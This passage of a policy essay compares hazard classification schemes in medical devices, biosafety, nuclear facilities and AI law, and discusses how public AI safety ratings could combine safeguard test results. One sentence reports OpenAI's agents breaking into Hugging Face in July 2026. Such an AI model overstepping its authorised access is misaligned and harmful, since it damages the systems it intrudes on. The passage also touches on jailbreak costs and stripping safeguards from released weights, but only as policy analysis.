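The EU may soon relax the rules. On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform that would lower the classification of certain devices (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*). The European Parliament's public health committee has kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, but the reform is not yet law. In early December 2026, the German association TÜV-Verband warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for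 patients. The warning may still be right, but the association's members include notified bodies, which would lose work under looser rules.

### Clearance by similarity to an earlier device

Most US class II devices that need a review go through a process called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, known as the predicate. This usually doesn't require a clinical trial. A new device that the FDA authorizes through a De Novo request can become a predicate for later ones.

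Critics argue that a device's similarity to an older one is poor evidence that it is safe. In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that the 510(k) process generally didn't evaluate whether devices were safe and effective, and recommended replacing it. DePuy's ASR XL hip implant had reached the US market through 510(k) without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010, after British records showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years.

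Small differences can also compound along a chain of predicates. Suppose each new device fails 5% more often than its predicate, a difference too small for a reviewer to notice. After 20 steps, the failure rate is about 2.7 times the original (1.05²⁰), although every device was substantially equivalent to the one before it. The marginal risks of successive AI models can compound in the same way.

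Both sides have used the same kind of recall data. Zuckerman and colleagues (2011) examined 113 devices that the FDA had recalled between 2005 and 2009 because they could cause serious injury or death. Of these, 80 had come through 510(k) and only 21 through premarket approval. Ralph Hall, a law professor who studied the same years, found that more than 99.5% of 510(k) clearances had not led to a recall of this kind. Both findings can be right because the FDA clears thousands of devices a year and approves only a few dozen original applications for class III devices. The low recall rate is somewhat reassuring about ordinary products. It is weaker evidence for implants, because their faults may take years to appear and someone must trace an injury to the device before it is recalled.

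The FDA declined to abolish 510(k). Its defenders point out that most new devices are small improvements on old ones and that special controls can require new test data. A full trial for each would keep better devices from patients for longer. The argument is strongest where the predicate has a good safety record and the changes really are small. (The FDA calls its most serious recalls "class I", although class I devices are its least hazardous.)

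### The EU AI Act's categories

The EU AI Act also bases most of its classes on a product's purpose. It has four risk levels, described in the European Commission's *AI Act*, and two routes into the high-risk level. The dates below include the changes made by the amendment of 8 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

| Level | Examples | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | Ban | February 2025 for eight practices, December 2026 for a ninth |
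| High, by listed use | Sorting CVs, scoring exams, assessing credit | Risk management, documentation and human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| High, as part of a regulated product | AI in robot-assisted surgery | Similar duties, checked along with the product | 2 August 2028 |
| Limited | Chatbots, AI-generated images | Disclosure that AI is involved | August 2026, with four more months for some existing systems |
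| Minimal | Spam filters | None | – |

In December 2026, an employer's CV-sorting program is already a high-risk system, but its maker doesn't yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. The requirements were originally due to apply to listed uses in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service guide updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

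Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mostly postponed deadlines and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. Critics who want stricter rules can also object to the delay, because it exempts more products. Systems already on the market before the new dates need not meet the requirements unless their design changes significantly.

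The AI Act's "high-risk" category brings less scrutiny than the top medical device class, though it sounds equivalent. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems can require a notified body. The maker of a CV-sorting program assesses its own product, whereas the maker of a class IIa hearing aid needs an outside review.

Medical software's risk level under the AI Act depends on its device class. The stroke program would be high-risk because a IIb device needs a notified body, while a medical app in class I generally would not be. If the EU lowered a program's device class to I, the program's AI Act risk level could therefore fall too, without anyone having examined the AI. The 2026 amendment moved machinery out of the part of the Act that applies directly to products, and the Commission must now write equivalent requirements into machinery law. The legal publisher Mondaq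 reported only a partial compromise for medical devices. They stay in that part, but by August 2027 the Commission must specify which duties it can limit where a product law already gives equal protection.

### A separate rule for general-purpose models

EU lawmakers added a chapter for general-purpose models because the original proposal classified only uses of AI. A model presents systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes it has if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer can contest that presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

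The AI Act sets a single threshold, so a model trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ operations is in the same class as one trained with 100 times as much. Under the Code of Practice of July 2025, developers that sign must make finer distinctions themselves by defining tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

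The code standardises the format of the tiers but not their thresholds. One company could start its cyber scale at a model that writes convincing phishing messages, and another at a model that breaks into a company network without human help. Both tiers would be measurable, and both companies could call them "tier 1". The Commission's AI Office could object to a tier that was plainly too high, but the code gives no number to compare it with.

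Developers can use the code to show how they comply, but only following a harmonised standard gives them a legal presumption that they do. By October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked for one for general-purpose models.

### Why intended use is a weak basis for general-purpose models

OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) explains that the class of a medical program depends on what its maker says it is for, rather than on how it works. This is reasonable for a pacemaker, which has one use. But suppose a general chatbot can read brain scans as well as the stroke program can, and its developer markets it only as a writing assistant. A doctor could upload the same scan to either and get the same answer, yet the stroke program would be a class IIb device and the chatbot wouldn't be a medical device.

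Under the AI Act, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on the legal duties for it. The original developer must then help, for example by passing on known failures and giving access for tests. The amended Act lifts the duty to help if the developer has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore change who is responsible for a danger by adding a sentence to its terms of use, even though this does not reduce the danger.

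Intended use is an even poorer guide to misuse. No developer intends its model to help with a biological weapon, and nobody intended OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. A classification based on intended use would have grouped those agents with other security-testing tools.

The 2026 amendment goes beyond intended use in two places. A part of a product now counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, even if its maker didn't design it to prevent harm. The ninth banned practice, which took effect on 2 December 2026, concerns AI that generates child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, as well as any system that lacks adequate safeguards and for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Whether an image generator is legal could therefore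 depend on its filters, which makes this part of the Act closer to a rating of residual risk than to a hazard class.

Use still matters for many harms. A language model can't unfairly reject job applicants until someone has it rank CVs, and whether it does harm then depends as much on the employer's procedures as on the model. Regulators can therefore sensibly class hiring, lending and exam marking by use. Help with weapons or hacking is different because a model that can provide it keeps that ability whatever it is deployed to do.

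### Classes based on the thing handled

Laboratories that study dangerous organisms can't judge risk by the purpose of the research, because a virus is just as infectious if it escapes from a vaccine project. Health authorities sort organisms into four risk groups according to how seriously they harm people, how easily they spread and whether treatments exist. Biosafety levels, also numbered 1 to 4, describe the precautions a laboratory takes. A harmless strain of *E. coli* needs only level 1, while Ebola virus needs level 4, where staff handle it in sealed cabinets or wear suits with their own air supply.

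The two numbers usually match, but the work matters too. HIV is in risk group 3, yet a hospital can test blood samples for it at level 2, whereas a laboratory that grows large amounts of the virus needs level 3. Keeping the organism's class separate from the laboratory's precautions makes such exceptions easy to express. (Anthropic made a similar separation in 2024, when its safety levels came to describe only safeguards.)

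The US Department of Energy classifies its nuclear facilities by the radioactive material inside them. An accident could have significant effects beyond the site at a category 1 facility, beyond the immediate area but within the site at a category 2 facility, and only locally at a category 3 facility. The numbering runs in the opposite direction to biosafety levels, where level 1 is the least dangerous.

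For most facilities, analysts divide the amount of each material by its threshold and add the results. In the department's 1992 standard, the category 2 threshold for plutonium-239 was 900 grams. A facility with 450 grams of plutonium-239 and 60% of the threshold amount of another material had a total of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. The total exceeded 1, so the facility was in category 2. The calculation assumes that safety systems such as filters don't work, so good filters can make a facility safer without lowering its category. A capability tier similarly leaves out a model's safeguards.

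Training compute is the closest equivalent AI has to an amount of material. It is easy to add up, and developers can estimate it before training begins. But developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of compute, whereas a gram of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1992. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would need only about 3.7 × 10²³ by 2027 (10²⁵ ÷ 3³). That is far below the EU's threshold, so the Commission would have to lower the threshold or designate the model individually to put it in the same class.

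## Whether there should be one public scale, and who should set it

US agencies have official hazard levels for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens, but each AI developer decides for itself when a model is dangerous. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November that names no author, would have federal agencies write common levels for AI. It argues that without common levels, regulators can't set requirements, examiners can't enforce them, and courts are less certain about who is liable. The comparison has some political support. *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) reported the same month that the Colorado senator wanted to regulate the most advanced models like nuclear weapons and airplanes.

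The case for a common scale rests on five claims:

1. Developers' scales differ in substance as well as wording.
2. These differences hide weaker standards from outsiders.
3. Companies lower their own standards when rivals have weaker ones.
4. Testers can measure whether a model has reached a common minimum.
5. A public body can keep the scale up to date.

### How much of the case has evidence

The published texts are strong evidence that the scales differ. Only nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared define capability thresholds. A model could meet OpenAI's upper threshold for biological weapons but not Anthropic's, or the reverse.

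The evidence that these differences hide weaker standards is mixed. According to Brundage (2026), outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. But a standard that is hard to check isn't always weak. In April 2026, Anthropic's main policy had no cyber threshold, yet the company released Claude Mythos Preview more cautiously than OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

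AI companies acknowledge that competition affects their standards. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider rivals' weaker safeguards, and Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its unconditional promise not to proceed without adequate protections. But nobody has shown that differences between scales cause this pressure. A company that fears falling behind a careless rival would have the same fear if both used the same scale. Common levels would remove the pressure only if the safeguards attached to them were also enforced on the rival.

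Whether testers can measure a common minimum depends on the danger. Anterola and colleagues found a usable test for cyberattacks and a rough measure for automated AI research, but too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons.

The claim that a public body could maintain the scale rests mostly on analogy with other industries. The UK AI Security Institute has shown that a government can build demanding tests, but models can outgrow them quickly, as happened with Zero Energy. Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) describes the limits of today's testing as a problem for US governance of new risks in general.

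Even if all five claims were true, they would support a common minimum better than a complete scale. A minimum is enough to stop companies from undercutting one another. A complete scale would also need agreement on the upper levels, where developers' definitions differ most and there is the least evidence.

### How California enforces a company's own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets AI developers set their own safety commitments but requires them to keep those commitments. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, describe their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and follow what they have written. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

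Suppose company A promises extra safeguards for any model that at least doubles a novice's chance of making a known pathogen, while company B promises them only at a tenfold increase. Both then release models that triple the chance, without the safeguards. Under SB 53, company A has broken the law and company B hasn't, although their models are equally dangerous. A clean record under the law is therefore evidence that a company did what it said, but not that its standard was adequate.

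The law defines the outcome companies have to consider. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But the law doesn't specify how likely that outcome must be, or which abilities would make it likely. One company could treat a one-in-100 chance as material, and another a one-in-1,000 chance.

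SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a stricter or more precise framework is easier to violate. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This requirement is useful because it lets the public see when a company weakens its framework, but it doesn't prevent the company from doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic each have their own risk tiers in their compliance documents, and neither company had to match the other's.

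New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, takes much the same approach. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have applied one standard to every covered developer, though courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. The governor and legislators later agreed to remove it.

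Illinois has a similar law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The incident reports could eventually give raters some of the outcome data they now lack. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. California's choices could lead to better checks on company frameworks, but common thresholds would probably need new legislation.

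### The FRONTIER Act and its licensed verifiers

Congress is considering a national version of these rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, partly to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released in June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares that draft with the state laws.

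The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, with an annual independent audit |
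| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

These tiers classify companies rather than levels of danger. A start-up that had spent $12 billion on AI development but earned only $3 billion would need no verifier, whatever its model could do. The summary gives a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, the power to raise the computing threshold but mentions no power to lower it. As with the EU's threshold, more efficient training would let equally capable models fall below it, and the law would not cover a developer that had trained only such models.

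The bill could still create a common minimum. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which must include thresholds for catastrophic risk. If those requirements set the highest level of danger at which safeguards could begin, every large developer would have to start safeguards at or below that level. If they specified only that each framework must contain a threshold, companies' scales would be as hard to compare as they are under SB 53.

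The licensed verifiers would judge whether a developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a popular assistant and a specialist tool each have an expected catastrophic harm of $2 billion a year, but the assistant has expected benefits of $50 billion and the tool has expected benefits of $1 billion. The assistant would pass and the tool would fail, though they are equally dangerous. Such a verdict may be a reasonable basis for deciding whether society should accept a model, but readers can't use it to work out which model is more dangerous.

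Verifiers would have access to unredacted records at any time, far more than outside raters get now. But each developer would hire its own verifier, which creates the same conflict of interest as in credit ratings. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. Companies would have to publish a redacted version of the separate annual audit. But the summary includes no requirement to publish the verifiers' assessments, so the public might never see the most informed judgement of a model.

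If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. This power wouldn't depend on a scale, because the Secretary would decide about one model at a time.

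Penalties would be heavier than California's. The limit is $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting 30 days could lead to a fine of up to $30 million. In return, states could no longer set their own rules for developers on audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary lists SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law among the laws this clause targets. Some of the bill's supporters want the state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, which seems sensible, since the minimum requirements don't exist yet.

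### Federal hazard levels and embedded examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes taking the choice of levels away from companies. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set AI hazard levels and the safeguards required at each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan for implementing them.

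Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as Pentagon staff already do at weapons factories. They would have full access to models and facilities and check during development whether the safeguards matched each model's level. Their work would cover national security but not content moderation or business decisions. Since the examiners would work for the government, a developer couldn't switch to a more lenient examiner.

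Of the current US proposals, this one would do most to make models comparable, because the same agencies would define the levels for every developer. It is also the least developed. It proposes no cut points, and the Energy Department's nuclear categories depend on amounts of radioactive material, which have no equivalent in AI. Six months looks very short for biology, where researchers still disagree about how much a model that scores well on tests adds to the real danger. Testing the levels against past incidents would help most with cyberattacks and escaped agents, because both have already happened.

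### Tests whose rules are secret

The White House already has a testing programme, but the public can't see its rules. It began with an executive order in early June 2026. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described open questions about what counted as a frontier model, how the review would work and whether it was truly voluntary. Days later, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the framework was final. The White House announced it without releasing the text (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*; CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

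If a company announced that its model had passed a secret government test, readers couldn't tell whether the test was harder than the UK's or whether the model's safeguards were on during testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes ways to strengthen the order, argues that Americans shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on faith in institutions. The same reasoning applies to a secret test. Its results may be useful to officials, who know the rules, but they can't serve as a public rating.

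### Other proposals, in Washington and abroad

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal framework, on 2 June. Khan (2026) notes that this was the day after the executive order and the same week that OpenAI's chief executive met congressional leaders. The blueprint warns about cyberattacks, biological misuse, autonomy, and early signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

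OpenAI's sequel, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, calls for harmonised transparency rules, stronger public institutions that could test models before release, and ways for governments and companies to pace frontier development. Common hazard levels aren't among these three stated aims. Under harmonised transparency rules, two companies could fill in the same form and still use different thresholds. The public tests could provide comparable results if the government published them.

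Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September on a draft Senate bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for legislation. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) highlighted the role for federal testing. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, replied for the libertarian Cato Institute that a federal law would help only if it replaced the states' rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. This argument supports a single set of legal duties, which Congress could create without a common scale.

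International agreement has gone less far. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Seoul commitments of 2024 at least required each company to set its own thresholds.

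| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Who sets the levels | Who tests or checks | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Each developer | The developer, with outside testers if it chooses | The framework, changes to it and a report on each new model |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Each developer, subject to federal minimum requirements | The developer, an auditor and, for the largest companies, a licensed verifier | The framework, model reports and a redacted audit |
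| Federal hazard levels | Unsigned proposal | Federal agencies | Federal examiners inside companies | The levels and an implementation plan |
| White House tests | Final since August, voluntary | Secret | The federal government | The programme's existence, but not its rules |
| OpenAI's part II | Company proposal | No common levels among its aims | Public institutions, with independent assessments | Whatever the harmonised transparency rules require |
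| Paris Call | Signed by six countries and ten companies | Nobody | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | The pledge itself |

### Objections to a common scale

Critics can object that a legal scale would lock in immature measures. AI tests age quickly. If the ability that a level measures doubled every six months and officials took two years to revise the level, that ability would have grown 16-fold by then. Legislators can reduce the problem by naming an agency in the law and leaving the tests to that agency, as the FRONTIER Act partly does. But the EU's energy labels are slow to change even though the Commission can revise them without a new law. The objection is strong against a detailed scale that names a test for each level, but weaker against a minimum, because a model far beyond the cut point still triggers the safeguards.

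Industry groups might update a scale faster than legislatures. Security specialists already score software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which no legislature has to amend. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar scale for jailbreaks. It rates jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Still, the software scale has had only four major versions since 2005, so keeping a standard out of the law doesn't guarantee frequent updates.

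Differences between scales can also reflect honest disagreement about risk. Experts disagree about how much a chatbot helps someone who lacks laboratory skills, and a common scale could suppress a minority view that turns out to be right. A minimum leaves room for stricter companies but overrules those that think a danger is exaggerated. Letting those companies set their own lower standard would be hard to justify, because the likely victims of a cyberattack have no say in a developer's threshold.

 

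The UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) puts the definition of harms and acceptable risks first among ten gaps in regulation. Scientists can estimate how dangerous a model is, but how much danger to accept is a political choice. That is a good reason for elected governments to set the minimum.

A single scale could spread one mistake to every developer. Suppose five developers set their thresholds independently, and each has a 20% chance of setting one dangerously high. The chance that all five are wrong is 0.03% (0.2⁵), whereas a common threshold with the same chance of error would have a 20% chance of being too high for all of them. For misuse, however, the common threshold is safer, because an attacker needs only one weakly protected model, and with separate thresholds the chance that at least one developer is wrong is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

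Letting developers keep their own thresholds but also requiring them to meet a common minimum would be safer still. An attacker would then find a gap only if the minimum and at least one company's threshold were both too high, which has about a 13% chance (0.2 × 0.67). The benefit would disappear if companies adopted the minimum as their own threshold and stopped doing their own analysis, as many investors did when they relied on credit ratings.

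Large firms would probably try to shape any official scale. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* describes an Anthropic proposal that would apply only to risks of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act has similar figures and gives the Commerce Secretary similar exclusive powers. The similarity doesn't prove that Anthropic influenced the bill, since SB 53 has nearly the same figures, but developers are plainly taking part in the debate.

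Developers now write the scales themselves. A public process would at least let outsiders see and challenge their proposals. Compliance costs are a smaller worry under the FRONTIER Act, because a company must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development before it needs an audit, and a $5 million audit would add no more than 0.5% to that. Finding enough experts is a harder problem, because agencies that can't hire them would have to rely on the companies' own staff to explain what the tests mean.

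Publishing the results of dangerous-capability tests could help attackers choose a model or learn which methods work. A detailed record of how a model solved a step in making a weapon could directly help a criminal, while a level such as "High" reveals much less. Gray Swan publishes each model's failure rate but keeps the test items private. Even a ranking of weak safeguards may not help a determined attacker much, since FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would cost about $58 with the right tools. Ordinary buyers are much less likely than attackers to run such tests themselves.

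These distinctions also weaken the case for keeping the whole White House framework secret. Officials could withhold the hacking tasks and any unknown software flaws while publishing the definition of a frontier model, the test conditions and the meaning of each result. When a test exposes a weakness the developer can fix, the tester can delay publishing the details until the fix is ready. That doesn't work for open-weight models, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Testers would need to examine those models before release.

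## Design choices for a comparable public rating

The publisher of a public AI rating can give each model one letter, as an energy label does for a fridge, or list several test results side by side. One letter is quicker to read but hides the reasons for it. Food regulators face the same choice, and researchers have tested both kinds of food label on thousands of shoppers.

### One grade or several results

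France's Nutri-Score gives each food one coloured grade for its overall nutritional quality. Britain's traffic-light labels show a separate colour for each of several nutrients. *Objective Understanding of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels* (Egnell, Talati and colleagues, 2018) compared these and three other labels in 12 countries. About 12,000 people ranked pizzas, cakes and breakfast cereals by nutritional quality, first without labels and then with one of the five.

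Compared with a label that gave only numbers, the Nutri-Score, a coloured summary grade, roughly tripled the odds of a larger improvement. Traffic lights, which colour separate results, raised the odds by 77%, and Australia's star rating, a summary grade without colours, raised them by 37%. Colour therefore probably mattered as well as the number of results. *Comparing the influence of front-of-pack nutrition labels on Saudi consumers’ understanding* also ranked the Nutri-Score first and traffic lights second.

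A summary grade also did better in a shopping experiment. Grummon, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Nutrition Info and Other Front-of-Package Labels and Simulated Food and Beverage Purchases*, gave 5,636 US adults a $35 budget in a simulated online grocery store. Labels that gave every food an overall rating, from poor to best, improved the healthfulness of people's choices by 2.4 points out of 100, compared with labels that appeared only on healthier foods. Separate ratings for saturated fat, sodium and added sugar, like a label US regulators had proposed, made no difference. The researchers suggest that shoppers struggled to combine three ratings that might conflict, though the labels also differed in design and in how they scored foods.

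*Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (2021) reports a trial in 60 supermarkets, where the labels' effects were on average 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. The Nutri-Score label increased purchases of the healthiest third of foods by 14% but didn't reduce purchases of other foods. A public AI grade might similarly increase use of the best-rated products without reducing use of the worst.

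These experiments also favoured summary grades somewhat, because they measured overall healthfulness. But a shopper who must avoid salt needs the salt figure. In *Big picture vs. small details*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report two small experiments with students that linked summary labels to people's overall impression of a food, and separate coloured results to accurate knowledge of its nutrients. They warn of a "health halo", in which a good overall grade leads people to overlook a bad ingredient.

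There is little comparable evidence for AI ratings. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built a public dashboard that grades 18 models on four kinds of risk, and surveyed 21 people who had tried it. Twenty said they understood what the score meant, but only ten said they understood what it didn't represent. Even these answers may overstate how well they understood it. In *Consumer understanding, preferences and acceptance of front-of-pack labels in Thailand*, 70% of people said they understood the country's numeric food label, yet people given that label picked the healthiest snack less often than those given a Nutri-Score.

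The evidence supports giving the general public a coloured summary grade with separate results beneath it. The Future of Life Institute already publishes company grades in roughly this form, with an overall letter and a breakdown by domain.

### Averages and worst results

A rater who publishes a summary grade needs a rule for combining the separate results. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's research centre, explains the options for indices that rank countries. It calls weights, including equal weights, "essentially value judgements". In an average, the weights also determine how much strength in one area makes up for weakness in another.

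Two invented chatbots, Heron and Kestrel, show the effect. The hazard level rates, from 1 to 4, what each chatbot could help someone do without safeguards. The safeguard results are the share of attacks each chatbot blocked when a tester used it through its developer's public service.

| | Heron | Kestrel |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard level, in all three areas | 3 | 3 |
| Biological attacks blocked | 97% | 78% |
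| Chemical attacks blocked | 94% | 76% |
| Cyber attacks blocked | 55% | 74% |
| Average | 82% | 76% |
| Worst result | 55% | 74% |
| Evidence level | Strong: two independent laboratories, 1,000 attacks in each area | Limited: the developer's own test, 50 attacks in each area |

Heron rates as safer than Kestrel when results are averaged, but less safe when each is rated by its worst result. In the average, Heron's excellent biological and chemical results offset its weak cyber result. If those two excellent results stayed the same, Heron would keep its lead in the average until its cyber result fell below 37%.

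A geometric mean, which multiplies the three results and takes the cube root, penalises weak results more heavily. Heron would still lead by 79% to 76% and keep its lead until its cyber result fell below about 48%. The OECD points out that a geometric mean gives a low scorer more reason to fix its weakest area. But neither kind of mean is suitable if strength in one area should never excuse weakness in another.

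An average also depends on how the rater divides up the areas. If Heron uses the same filter for biological and chemical requests, the average counts one strength twice. Merging those two areas into a single weapons area would give Heron an average of 75.25% and Kestrel 75.5%, so Kestrel would come first although neither model had changed. The OECD advises repeating the calculation with different indicators, weights and rules, then publishing the range of plausible results. For these two models, the rater should report that the average doesn't establish which is safer.

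Real models show the same pattern. Emmerson and colleagues tested each request in several forms, such as a casual rewording or a realistic work scenario. Their dashboard lets users switch between a model's average score and its worst-case score, which counts only the lowest score on each request. Llama 3.1 8B had a slightly higher average than Gemma 4 31B (72.4 versus 72.35), but a much lower worst-case score (35.8 versus 50.3). Across all 18 models, the worst-case score was 15 to 37 points below the average.

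That worst-case score is still partly an average, because the dashboard averages the lowest scores across requests and then across kinds of risk. A model could do badly on cyberattacks and still get a good overall grade. A strict worst-result rule would base the grade on the model's weakest area.

A worst-result rule has drawbacks too. Heron's developer would get no credit for improving its biological safeguards from 97% to 99%, though this would cut successful attacks by two thirds. Chance also tends to push the lowest result below a model's true rate. If that rate were 75% in every area and a tester tried 50 attacks in each, the lowest of three results would average about 70%, and the lowest of ten about 66%. A rater that tested more areas would therefore tend to give the same model a lower grade, so two raters can compare worst results only if they test the same areas with similar numbers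 of attempts.

The average result suits a rating of ordinary use, but the worst result is a better guide to deliberate misuse because attackers look for the weakest safeguard. The rating should use the worst result only where the hazard level is high, since poor cyber safeguards matter little on a model that can't help with a cyberattack.

### One model, several ways of releasing it

A rater might want to include hazard in the summary grade as well. Emmerson and colleagues let users do this with a slider that combines a model's safety score *s* with its score *c* on a general capability index:

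score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

The user chooses *w*, the weight on capability. Suppose one model scores 80 on safety and 60 on capability, and another scores 60 on safety and 20 on capability. The first leads 80 to 60 when *w* is 0, but the second leads 69 to 57 when *w* is 0.5.

The slider makes the designer's assumption visible, but each developer could advertise the setting that made its own model look best. A reader who saw only the combined score also couldn't tell whether a low score came from weak safeguards or high ability. A public rating would be clearer if it reported hazard and safeguards separately.

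The hazard level matters most when safeguards can be removed. Suppose Kestrel's developer publishes the model's weights while still offering the original service. Anyone who downloads Kestrel can remove its safeguards, so a cautious rater would assume the downloaded version blocks none of a determined attacker's requests.

| Release | Hazard level | Average | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron, public service | 3 | 82% | 55% |
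| Kestrel, public service | 3 | 76% | 74% |
| Kestrel, published weights | At least 3 | 0% | 0% |

Heron's service is now safer than Kestrel's open release under either rule. The open release's hazard level could even rise, because users can retrain a downloaded model or connect it to other tools. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* similarly assumes more harm from published weights than from public access. If Kestrel's hazard level were 1, publishing the weights would matter much less, because removing the safeguards wouldn't expose a dangerous ability.

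Kestrel's service rating hasn't changed and is still useful to a company that wants to know whether its own customers could misuse the service. But a regulator should judge Kestrel by the open release, because an attacker blocked by the service can download the weights instead.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends reporting safeguards for each major way of deploying a model, because protections may differ between access levels and platforms. This takes more work than giving each model one rating. A rater could reduce the work by testing hazard once, without safeguards, and repeating only the safeguard tests for each release. GovAI also sketches composite "safeguard levels" that would cover access controls and monitoring as well as the model's own defences, because most current tests assess only the model.

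### Showing how strong the evidence is

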